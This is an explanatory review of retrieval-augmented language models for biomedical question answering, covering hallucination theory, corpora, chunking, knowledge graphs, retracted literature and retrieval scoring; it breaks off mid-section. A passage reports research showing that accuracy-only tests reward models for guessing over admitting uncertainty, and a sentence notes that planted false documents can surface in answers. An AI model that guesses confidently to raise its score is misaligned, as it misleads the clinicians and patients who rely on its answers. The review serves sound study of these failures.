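# Retrieval-augmented language models for reducing hallucination in biomedical question answering and information extraction

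## Why language models get medical facts wrong and what retrieval is meant to fix

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write new text one small piece at a time. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program first searches an external source, such as a database of medical papers, and then gives the results to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and tested it on Wikipedia articles and trivia questions. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 143 papers from 2022 to 2025 that apply it to biomedical or healthcare tasks.

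Retrieval has drawn interest because language models produce medical statements that read well but are wrong, in the same tone as correct ones. Researchers call fluent output a hallucination when it is false or when its stated source does not support it.

### Answering from memory

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. After training, the parameters stay fixed. When someone asks what causes painful urination, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, without consulting any documents. What a model can state from training alone is called its parametric knowledge.

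Language models learn a fact much better when it appears often in their training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured this on general trivia in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "Where was Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten such documents existed and more than 55% when about ten thousand did.

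Kandpal and colleagues' count of relevant documents is crude, since only about 60% of a sample of 300 that they read held anything relevant to the question. Still, the rest of their data does not fit the explanation that rare questions are simply harder. People who could read the background text did best on the rare questions. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, its accuracy on those questions fell, most of all where many documents had been deleted.

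Larger models learn more rare facts, but the improvement with size is slow. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend line and estimated that a model would need a quadrillion parameters (a quintillion in another passage) to do well on questions with little support in the training data. The line was based on a few models from 2022, so it is a poor forecast of what later models can do. How often a fact appears in the training data still matters for medicine, because common illnesses are covered widely in textbooks, leaflets and patient forums, while a rare metabolic disorder or an unusual drug interaction may appear in only a handful of papers.

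### Why the model guesses

A model that lacks a fact could output "I don't know" instead of a false answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models often don't, with one argument about training and another about scoring.

The training argument turns the model into a judge. Take any statement and call it valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. This judge will make some mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues prove that the mistakes put a floor under the model's own rate of false output:

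$$E \geq 2J - \frac{V}{W} - \delta$$

Here E is the probability that the model generates an error, and J is the judge's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The fraction is the number of valid statements, V, divided by the number of erroneous ones, W. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. So a model that cannot tell true from false on some subject will generate falsehoods about it after this first stage of training.

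As a rule of thumb, the result means that a model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern is at least about the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, and models repeat those too.

Some medical facts follow patterns that a model can learn from examples. Drugs whose names end in "-olol", for instance, are mostly beta blockers. Other facts are much closer to arbitrary ones like birthdays, such as one patient's reaction to one drug, described in one case report. The bound applies to models after the first stage of training, before developers refine them, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions from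 a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

Later training ought to move models in that direction, but the way models are scored discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. On a question with four options, a blind guess therefore earns a quarter of a point more on average than "I don't know". Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose and tune models by such scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

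Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors. The researchers also tested a safeguard on four leading models, in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. This reduced wrong answers in every model but also reduced right ones, so a developer watching accuracy alone would reject it. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident.

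### Knowledge that stops

Models also make errors because their training data ends at a fixed date, called the knowledge cutoff. Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare*, give the example of a user who asks about KP.3, a variant of the COVID-19 virus that had just become dominant in the United States. A model whose training data ends before KP.3 appeared has no information about it. A model trained a little later may keep describing KP.3 as dominant long after other variants have replaced it, because its training text does.

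The statistical account of guessing doesn't cover that second case. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, sets out the framework from which Kalai's work grew. It defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it generates a statement absent from Wikipedia. By this definition, a model that repeats a withdrawn treatment recommendation word for word has made no error, even if a doctor would consider the recommendation wrong. Better calibration or more willingness to abstain would not obviously help, since the statement's frequent appearance in the training data gives the model statistical grounds for high confidence.

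### False, unsupported and out of date

Medical answers can thus go wrong in ways that call for different checks. One example is an exam question in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) about a 27-year-old man with pain on urination. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The right answer is infection with *Chlamydia trachomatis*. According to the supporting passage supplied with the question, from the standard textbook *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, at least a third of men with this infection have no evident signs of urethritis, and these men generally have white cells in their urine.

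- A model that blames *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis, has made a false statement.
- A model that writes "doxycycline treats this infection" and cites the *Harrison's* passage has made a statement its source does not support. Doxycycline does treat chlamydia, but the passage is about symptoms and urine findings.
- A model that states today that KP.3 is the dominant COVID-19 variant in the United States has made a statement that was once true.

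Factuality is whether a statement is true according to established medical knowledge. Lewis and colleagues had human judges assess it by whether trusted external sources could corroborate the statement. Faithfulness is whether the passages given to the model support the statement, even if it is false. The doxycycline sentence is factual but unfaithful. If a search returns a news article from the summer of 2024 and the model correctly reports from it that KP.3 is dominant, the answer is faithful but no longer factual.

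Papers on hallucination often make a related distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Faithfulness is the stricter requirement, because a statement fails it even when the passages don't mention the matter. Completeness is the share of the facts needed for an adequate answer that the answer includes. Telling the patient that he probably has chlamydia is true and supported by the textbook, but the answer is incomplete if it omits that his girlfriend may need treatment too.

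### The basic pipeline

RAG changes what the model has in front of it when it writes. In its simplest form the process has five steps.

1. Index. Before anyone asks a question, developers take a document collection (the body of texts the system can search), cut each document into passages and store these in a form that software can search quickly. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, cut 18 medical textbooks into about 126,000 passages.
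2. Query. The user's question, as typed, becomes the search query. For multiple-choice questions Xiong and colleagues kept the answer options out of the query, on the ground that a real question arrives without options.
3. Rank. A component called the retriever scores passages by their estimated relevance to the query, using shared words or a learned measure of similar meaning, and returns the k highest-ranked, the top-k. Xiong and colleagues used 32 by default.
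4. Insert. The software puts those passages into the prompt, the text the model receives, together with the question.
5. Generate. The model writes its answer token by token as before, except that the probability of each token now depends on the passages as well as on the question.

Conventional RAG searches once and generates an answer from the results without filtering them. He et al. write the process as y = G(q, S(q, R(q, K))), where the retriever R searches the knowledge collection K for the query q, an optional second stage S re-sorts the results, and the model G generates the answer y.

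The 2020 version was more elaborate at the last two steps. Lewis and colleagues gave the model one passage at a time and combined the results. For a question x, an answer y and passages z,

$$p(y \mid x) \;\approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor, p(z | x), is the retriever's estimate of how relevant the passage is to the question. The second, p(y | x, z), is the probability that the model gives the answer when provided with the question and that passage. Suppose the retriever returns three passages for the young man's symptoms, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives "*Chlamydia trachomatis*" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 with the respective passages. The answer's total probability is 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.71. An answer that only the third passage supports can gain at most 0.1 from it. Lewis and colleagues also built a variant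 that computes the sum separately for each token, so different words of one answer can draw on different passages. In both versions, they trained the retriever's question encoder together with the model.

Most current systems drop the sum, place all the passages in one prompt, and let the model generate from p(y | x, z₁, …, z_k) in a single run. Xiong and colleagues, for instance, put the retrieved passages before the question, using off-the-shelf retrievers and models that were not trained to work together. This approach is easier to build, works with commercial models whose parameters are not public, and lets the model answer questions that require reading two passages together. However, the sum gives a passage with low relevance little weight, whereas in a single prompt the retriever's score determines only which passages are included and perhaps their order. The model's own processing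 alone then determines how much an irrelevant or mistaken passage affects the answer.

The model still uses its parametric knowledge when it is given retrieved passages. On one set of general questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, using either parametric knowledge or indirect clues in the passages.

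### Three hopes

People who recommend retrieval for medicine usually hope it will do several things, and it helps to consider these separately because retrieval could achieve some without the others.

One hope is that retrieval supplies facts the model lacks, and there is some evidence that it helps with rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues added three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search to each prompt, accuracy rose at every level of rarity and rose most for the rarest facts, although the search was slightly worse at finding these. For medical exams, textbooks generally contain the needed knowledge. Two physicians checked 100 of the American questions collected by Jin and colleagues and judged that a set of 18 textbooks held enough to answer 88 of them. But a system may not find the right paragraph, and the model may not need it. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored lower with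 retrieval than without it on all three of their exam sets.

Retrieval can also supply newer facts, because updating a document collection takes far less computation than retraining a model. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. Their system correctly named 70% of the 2016 office-holders when it used a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 office-holders when it used a 2018 copy. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy was 12% or lower. Swapping the collection changed the answers without any retraining. Medical questions are harder to update this way. Each office had one holder, whom each copy of Wikipedia named consistently, but a collection of medical literature keeps old recommendations alongside the new ones.

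Retrieval is also meant to let readers check the answer. A doctor can read a retrieved passage and a librarian can correct it, but neither can directly read the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. The check is useful only if the answer rests on the passage shown, and it may not. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly.

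Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. A search can find nothing, and some questions have no published answer. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues count retrieval among the effective remedies for hallucination, but they argue that as long as tests reward only accuracy, a model with search will still score higher by guessing when it is unsure.

### The tasks and the usual tests

The main medical uses of RAG are question answering and information extraction. A question-answering system takes a question and returns an answer, either as free text or as a choice among given options. Information extraction turns free text into structured records. From the *Harrison's* passage, an extraction system might produce the record "chlamydial urethral infection – has finding – white cells in urine". An extraction system already has the text it needs to read, so retrieval has to supply something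 else, such as a definition or the correct code for a disease. Faithfulness to the text also matters more in extraction, because a true relation that the text does not state is still an error.

Question-answering research often uses the same five test sets. Xiong and colleagues combined questions from all five into MIRAGE, a benchmark of 7,663 questions.

- MedQA consists of licensing-exam questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, many of them long patient cases; 12,723 are in English, and researchers usually report results on 1,273 of these.
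- MedMCQA, from Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, holds about 194,000 short four-option questions in 21 subjects from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) describes them as more about knowledge and less about problem-solving than the American exam questions.
- PubMedQA asks research questions, each tied to the abstract of a published paper, with "yes", "no" or "maybe" as the answer.
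- BioASQ is a series of competitions in searching and answering questions from the biomedical literature; MIRAGE uses 618 of its yes/no questions.
- The medical part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, covers six subjects, which *MedMASLab* (2026) lists as anatomy, clinical knowledge, professional medicine, medical genetics, college medicine and college biology.

The name PubMedQA covers two different tests, and their scores are not comparable. In the original, the model receives the abstract and has to read it correctly. Xiong and colleagues removed the abstracts, so a system has to find the evidence itself.

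All five datasets in MIRAGE are multiple-choice and scored by accuracy. A random guess therefore earns, on average, a quarter of a point on the exam questions and half a point on BioASQ, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for rewarding guesses. Accuracy also measures only whether the chosen option is right, so a model can correctly pick *Chlamydia trachomatis*, justify it with a claim that none of the retrieved passages contains, and receive full marks.

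## What is searched: literature, guidelines, databases and knowledge graphs

A retriever can return only what is in its collection. The MedRAG toolkit, which Xiong and colleagues released with their MIRAGE benchmark, includes four text collections and a fifth, MedCorp, that combines them.

| Collection | Documents | Passages | What counts as a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 23.9 million | 23.9 million | One title and abstract |
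| StatPearls | 9,330 | 301,200 | One paragraph, with the headings above it |
| Textbooks | 18 | 125,800 | Up to 1,000 characters |
| Wikipedia | 6.5 million | 29.9 million | A piece cut by the same software as the textbooks |
| MedCorp | 30.4 million | 54.2 million | All of the above |

### What each source is good for

PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, lists more than 36 million articles. MedRAG uses a subset with valid titles and abstracts. PubMed is well suited to finding research results, including recent ones and those on rare diseases. But an abstract summarises a single study, which other studies may contradict, and details such as doses, exclusions and less common side effects often appear only in the full paper. MedRAG leaves out full papers, although a related archive, PubMed Central, offers many of them free.

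StatPearls is a reference work that clinicians consult while treating patients. Its articles are close to the questions that arise in patient care, but there are fewer than ten thousand of them. The 18 textbooks explain what medical students have to learn, but go out of date between editions. Wikipedia supplies more than half of MedCorp's passages, many of them unrelated to medicine. Whether a collection helps depends on the question. Textbooks and StatPearls, for example, helped GPT-3.5 only with exam questions. Li and Zhu (2026), in *MRAG*, also found that general text helped GPT-3.5 less than medical text did.

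MedRAG has no separate collection of clinical guidelines, but He and colleagues list guidelines among the sources that medical systems use, along with health records and genomic databases. Guidelines state what to do for which patients, and that is usually what a clinician wants to know. However, they differ between countries and hospitals, and a collection may still contain superseded ones.

In a hospital, a system may also search the patient's own record, including notes, laboratory results and radiology reports. No published source contains these facts. Whether a patient can take metformin, for instance, depends partly on how a recent kidney function test, found in the record, compares with the minimum safe level, found in the drug's label or a guideline. Records can be unreliable because clinicians copy old notes forward, use ambiguous abbreviations and write down suspected diagnoses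 that they later rule out.

### Cutting documents into passages

A textbook is too long to fit in a prompt, and a single relevance score for a chapter would reveal little about any one paragraph in it, so developers split long documents into passages. Most PubMed abstracts are short enough to keep whole. Xiong and colleagues followed the structure of StatPearls articles and made each paragraph a passage. They split textbooks with a general-purpose program that looks for natural breaks but enforces a maximum length. Venkatesh, Sudhakaran and Om Kumar (2026), in *Beyond text*, split full papers into sections and then into passages of at most 1,500 characters, recording the paper and section each passage came from.

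Splitting a document into passages can separate a statement from the words that limit it. Suppose a guideline has the heading "Severe kidney disease", then a paragraph on blood tests, then the sentence "Give 250 mg every 12 hours." If the split falls just before that sentence, the passage with the dose no longer mentions kidneys. A search for the dose in kidney disease may then miss the passage. It may instead turn up in a search for the drug's usual dose, and a model that repeats it faithfully will present a reduced dose as the standard one. Splitting can also separate a trial result from the patients it applies to or, in relation extraction, a drug from the side effect that the next sentence attributes to it.

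Attaching the headings to each paragraph, as Xiong and colleagues did with StatPearls, would prevent this error. Another remedy is to search short passages but give the model the whole section around each one. When Venkatesh and colleagues tried this, the answers scored lower on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of a reference answer's wording reappears in the same order. Eight passages of up to 1,500 characters gave 0.262, and four section extracts of up to 2,500 characters gave 0.221. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the drop to the irrelevant text around a good passage. That may be right, but the model also received half as many separate pieces of evidence, and overlap with a short reference summary would not show whether an answer stated a dose with its condition.

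### Tables and figures

Many collections contain only running text. Abstracts have no tables or figures. When Venkatesh and colleagues extracted text from full papers, they kept the paragraphs of each section, so any table outside those paragraphs was lost. This matters in medicine because dose adjustments, trial results by subgroup and side-effect rates usually appear in tables, and survival curves in figures.

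The same study tested whether figures can help a text search. The collection held 29,532 papers from PubMed Central, of which 20,295 had full text and figures and the rest only abstracts. This made about 1.1 million text passages and 82,369 figure captions. For each question, the system searches the figures in four ways: by keywords in the caption, by the caption's meaning according to two different models, and by the image itself. It keeps at most five figures. It then raises the relevance score of text passages that come from the same papers as those figures:

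$$s' = s + 2 \cdot \max_f \left[ w_f \cdot \max(0,\ \text{sim}(c,f) - 0.8) \right]$$

Here s is the score of passage c from the text search, w is a weight between 0 and 1 for how well figure f ranked, and sim is the similarity between the passage and the figure's caption, which is at most 1. The bonus is therefore at most 0.4. Finally, the system adds the first 180 characters of the three best captions to the prompt with the passages, but gives no images to the model that writes the answer.

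Venkatesh and colleagues tested this on 290 BioASQ questions that call for a paragraph-length answer, and judged that 84 of them needed figures. The bonus barely changed the ranking. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, rose from 0.833 to 0.836, and ROUGE-L did not improve. Adding the captions to the prompt raised ROUGE-L from 0.262 to 0.268. When the researchers shortened the text passages to 900 characters each, the gain shrank to 0.002, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

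There is little reason to build a figure search based on these numbers, though the test may have been poor at detecting a benefit. One of the questions labelled as needing figures is about the function of the yeast gene Spt6. The reference answer is a few sentences that could be written from the text of the papers, and the figures add the experimental evidence behind it. An answer scored by word overlap with that reference would get little credit for information found only in a figure. A question about the value at one point on a survival curve would be a harder test, and captions alone would rarely be enough to answer it.

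### Databases and knowledge graphs

Much biomedical knowledge is also available in structured form. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes). *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks* (Joy and Su, 2025) introduces BTE-RAG, a system that retrieves triples instead of passages. It uses BioThings Explorer, a service that sends one query to 61 biomedical databases and combines the results.

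1. Recognise the entities. Software finds the drugs, diseases or genes in the question and links each to a standard identifier, so that a brand name and a generic name lead to the same entry.
2. Query the databases. Each query gives one entity and the type of thing wanted. To find the gene through which a drug acts on a disease, BTE-RAG asks for genes linked to the drug and, separately, for genes linked to the disease.
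3. Turn the triples into text. The databases return entities, the relations between them and the source of each relation. The software writes these out as short sentences of the form "drug X inhibits gene Y".
4. Generate. The sentences go into the prompt with the question, either all of them or only those most similar to the question.

Joy and Su made three sets of questions from DrugMechDB, a database in which experts have recorded, step by step, how drugs work on diseases. They tested both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with and without retrieved facts.

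The first set has 798 questions, each asking which gene matters most in how a given drug treats a given disease. With retrieval, GPT-4o mini answered 75.8% of them correctly instead of 51%, and GPT-4o answered 78.6% instead of 69.8%. Retrieval corrected 245 of GPT-4o mini's wrong answers and 119 of GPT-4o's. The net gains were smaller, so the retrieved facts must also have turned roughly 50 right answers into wrong ones for each model.

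The second set has 201 questions about which metabolite or other biochemical substance a drug affects. Names of such substances vary, so Joy and Su computed each answer's similarity to the reference answer and counted those scoring 0.90 or above. That count rose from 28 to 51 for GPT-4o mini and from 30 to 53 for GPT-4o when the prompt included only the 20% of sentences most similar to the question, though about three quarters of the answers still scored below 0.90.

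Retrieval made little difference on the third set, 842 questions asking for a drug that treats a disease by acting on a given biological process. GPT-4o's close matches rose from 129 to 144. Here the model needed all the retrieved sentences, and dropping more than 40% of them removed the benefit. The scoring may partly explain the low numbers, because the set accepts only one drug per question, although several can treat the same disease through the same process.

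Joy and Su also identified the entities in advance for their tests. Real systems go wrong at this step, since a user may misspell a drug or describe a disease without naming it. Each question came from an expert-curated pathway. Databases tend to hold that sort of fact but are sparse on other subjects, such as the microbiome, and a triple rarely includes the dose or patient group that a guideline would give. Joy and Su warn that a wrong relation in any of the 61 databases can pass into the model's prompt.

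Developers can also build a graph from text automatically. *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI* (2025) describes a graph of over 43,200 causal relations from 5,000 abstracts on age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. On simple true-or-false questions, using the graph raised the score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 78.2% to 95.6%. Models with 70 billion parameters, which already scored 97–98%, gained almost nothing. The smaller model also gained more on BTE-RAG's gene questions.

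### Letting the model write the database query

BTE-RAG builds its queries from fixed templates, whereas in the earlier *GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) the language model writes them itself. GeneGPT connects Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). The prompt explains how to query the databases through web addresses, gives worked examples and ends with the user's question. When Codex writes a web address followed by an arrow, a program stops the model, calls the address and pastes the raw result into the text. Codex then continues from there.

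One of their questions asks for the function of the gene associated with the genetic variant rs1241371358. Codex looked up the variant and found the gene LRRC23, then looked up that gene and answered that it is "predicted to be active in cytosol", the fluid inside a cell. Some questions need more than one tool. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) explains that to name the gene a DNA sequence comes from, a system has to match the sequence with a program called BLAST and then query the gene records.

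The best-scoring version of GeneGPT averaged 0.83 on nine sets of 50 genomics questions. The version of Microsoft's Bing that answered from web pages averaged 0.44, and ChatGPT without retrieval averaged 0.12. Bing scored zero on linking variants to genes and on locating DNA sequences, because hardly any web pages contain the particular sequence. It scored higher than GeneGPT on naming genes associated with a disease (0.84 against 0.66), probably because many web pages discuss those genes.

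Direct queries also fail in ways that a text search does not. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) reports that GeneGPT's method performs worse with smaller models, which build faulty web addresses or misread the returned records.

### What general prose leaves out

A collection of accurate documents can still mislead by what it omits. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) examined this for medicines in *LABEL*. An indication is a condition that a drug treats, and a contraindication is one that makes the drug dangerous to take. For example, ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, can worsen muscle weakness in people with myasthenia gravis. Rayeed and colleagues took 574 drugs from a knowledge graph, drew three indications and three contraindications for each, and checked whether the drug's Wikipedia article or any of 40 PubMed abstracts about it named each condition. Half of the abstracts came from a search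 specifically for side effects and contraindications.

Wikipedia and PubMed together named 29% of the indications and 16% of the contraindications. To keep a drug's fame from distorting the comparison, Rayeed and colleagues compared each drug with itself. With three facts of each kind for every drug, their measure comes down to

$$OR = \frac{\sum_d I_d^{+} \, C_d^{-}}{\sum_d I_d^{-} \, C_d^{+}}$$

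where I⁺ and I⁻ are the numbers of a drug's indications that the text names and omits, and C⁺ and C⁻ are the same for contraindications. A drug with two of three indications named but only one of three contraindications adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the top and 1 × 1 = 1 to the bottom. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. For Wikipedia and PubMed combined, the ratio was 2.19.

The drug labels required by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showed no such gap. For the 472 drugs with a label, the full text contained 23.7% of indications and 22.9% of contraindications, a ratio of 1.05. The "Contraindications" section contained only 2.6% of the contraindications. Most of the others found in the labels were in the boxed warning, the general warnings and the section on specific groups of patients. A developer who indexes only the "Contraindications" section will therefore miss nearly all the contraindications.

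These percentages are low partly because the knowledge graph is very specific. It may list "adult-onset myasthenia gravis" where a label has "myasthenia gravis", and the matching software counts that as an omission. The software also misses paraphrases. These errors affect both kinds of fact, though perhaps not equally, and are unlikely to explain the gap, given the contrast between prose and labels.

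Rayeed and colleagues then tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. A prose passage that named the right condition helped at least as much with contraindications as with indications, so the models could use safety facts they were given. Replacing the prose with an extract from the FDA label raised accuracy on contraindications from 40.0% to 55.8% when the label named the condition, but lowered it by 4.9 points when the label did not. The label named the condition in only 135 of the 346 questions, so the average gain was only about 3 points. Sending safety questions to the labels is sensible, but the system also has to detect when the label has no answer.

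### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers that turn out to be seriously wrong or fraudulent, but the text stays in circulation. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited and five recent ones. They asked each tool for an overview of the article's topic and for relevant papers, without mentioning retraction. Microsoft Copilot had the lowest rate, including the retracted article without a warning in 2 of 15 cases (13%). SciSpace, a tool made for researchers, did so in 8 (53%).

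The researchers also asked for a summary of the article and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight articles. The three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any article. OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals that the researchers assessed separately, did well in the topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted articles. The study could not establish whether the tools failed to retrieve the retraction notices or retrieved them but did not use them. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several research tools rely on databases that are not updated regularly.

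In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek based one. DeepSeek's low count doesn't necessarily show caution, since a system that failed to find the papers would get the same result.

A model cannot be relied on to recognize retracted papers from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted. Their training text may be one reason. According to *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), peS2o, a large body of scientific text used for training, contains about 48% of the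 retracted health and biology papers that the researchers looked for. The researchers also checked 145 retracted papers from all fields that were in peS2o, and for 115 of them they found no mention of the retraction anywhere in it.

Retracted papers therefore have to be marked in the collection, and their status is easy to look up. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers, correctly marked 392 of 397 retracted papers in the same study. Removing the marked papers would still leave later work that cites them. Of the 397 papers, 212 were cited at least once by work published a year or more after the retraction, though the researchers could not determine how many of those citations relied on the withdrawn findings. Content from false documents planted in a collection can also appear in the answer.

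## Finding the relevant passages

A prompt has room for only a few dozen passages, so a collection as large as MedCorp can contain the right passage and still not help if the retriever misses it. Retrievers pick passages by comparing words, learned representations of meaning, or both.

### Ranking by shared words

The standard word-based method is BM25, short for Best Matching 25, which dates from the 1990s. It scores a passage d against a query q as follows:

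$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words t in the query. The logarithm measures how rare a word is, where N is the number of passages in the collection and n_t is the number that contain the word. The fraction measures how prominent the word is in this passage, where f is the number of times it occurs, |d| is the length of the passage in words, and L is the average passage length. The constant k₁ limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b, between 0 and 1, sets how much the score drops for long passages. Common settings are k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

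Suppose the query is "urethritis pain" and the collection has 1,000 passages averaging 100 words. If 5 passages contain "urethritis" and 400 contain "pain", the rarity weights are 5.20 for "urethritis" and 0.92 for "pain".

| Passage | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words, "urethritis" once | 5.20 × 1.00 | 5.20 |
| 200 words, "urethritis" once | 5.20 × 0.71 | 3.69 |
| 100 words, "pain" five times | 0.92 × 1.77 | 1.63 |
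| 100 words, "inflammation of the urethra" | no shared words | 0 |

The last passage may well be the best of the four, but BM25 can't find it. BM25 is fast, though, and it matches exact names, which is useful for genes and drugs. In *Efficient and Reproducible Biomedical Question Answering using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Stuhlmann, Saxer and Fürst (2025) timed it at 82 milliseconds per query on 2.4 million PubMed abstracts.

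### Ranking by learned meaning

Dense retrieval can match "urethritis" with "inflammation of the urethra". An encoder, which is a neural network, converts each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and training gives similar vectors to texts that belong together. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MedCPT*, describe a retriever of this kind for PubMed, with one encoder for queries and another for articles. The relevance of an article to a query is the inner product of their vectors, E(q) and E(d):

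$$\text{rel}(q,d)=E(q)^{\top}E(d)$$

The software computes the inner product of two vectors by multiplying them number by number and adding the results, so (1, 2) and (3, 1) give 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Article vectors don't depend on the question, so the software can compute millions of them in advance. When a question arrives, the software computes only the question's vector and looks for the articles whose vectors have the highest inner products with it.

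The encoders learned from PubMed's search logs for 2020 to 2022. If a user typed a query and clicked an article, Jin and colleagues counted the two as a match, which gave them 255 million pairs after they had removed searches for particular authors or journals. They then used contrastive training, which takes a batch B of pairs and treats the articles that belong to other queries as wrong answers. For query i, training reduces the loss

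$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\ln\frac{\exp\left(E(q_i)^{\top}E(d_i)\right)}{\sum_{m\in B}\exp\left(E(q_i)^{\top}E(d_m)\right)}$$

where d_i is the article the user clicked and the sum covers every article in the batch. Suppose there are three articles. If the clicked one scores 5 and the others 3 and 1, the loss is 0.14. If the clicked one scores 3 and another scores 5, the loss is 2.14, and training adjusts the encoders more strongly. A mirror-image loss compares each article with all the queries, and pairs with more clicks count for more.

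### Measuring a search

Suppose a question needs four facts and the retriever returns five passages. Three of them are relevant, but all three state the same fact.

- Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, here 60%. Medical experts in one audit put it at only 21.8%.
- Coverage is the share of needed facts that at least one retrieved passage states, here 25%.
- The miss rate is the share of queries for which no retrieved passage is relevant. This query would not count as a miss.

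Listing the facts that each question needs is laborious, so most studies instead report recall, the share of all relevant passages in the collection that the retriever returned. Many also report nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages are ranked nearer the top. Each relevant passage in the first ten places adds 1/log₂(rank + 1), and the score is the total as a percentage of the total for a perfect ranking. If the collection has two relevant passages, ranking them 1st and 3rd gives a score of 92, while ranking them 5th and 10th gives 41. All these measures depend on people judging which passages are relevant, and a useful passage that nobody judged usually counts as irrelevant.

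Dense retrieval has no clear lead over BM25 on medical text. On five standard sets of biomedical and scientific queries, MedCPT's encoders averaged 44.3 and BM25 averaged 45.4. Stuhlmann and colleagues searched abstracts for the evidence behind BioASQ questions and measured a recall of 54% for BM25 and 27% for MedCPT. BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical text but not on matched pairs of queries and articles, reached 7%. Training on such pairs evidently matters, since the model underlying MedCPT scored 5.9 on COVID-19 queries before contrastive training and 69.7 after it.

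Most of the PubMed queries in MedCPT's training data were short keywords, so the model may handle long patient histories poorly. Dense retrieval also misses important distinctions. Jin and colleagues note that a search for the gene MAP3K3 also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7, and that users can't tell why from the similarity score.

### Combining two rankings

BM25 and dense retrievers miss different passages, so many systems run both. Their scores are on different scales, and reciprocal rank fusion gets round this by using only the position of a passage in each list:

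$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

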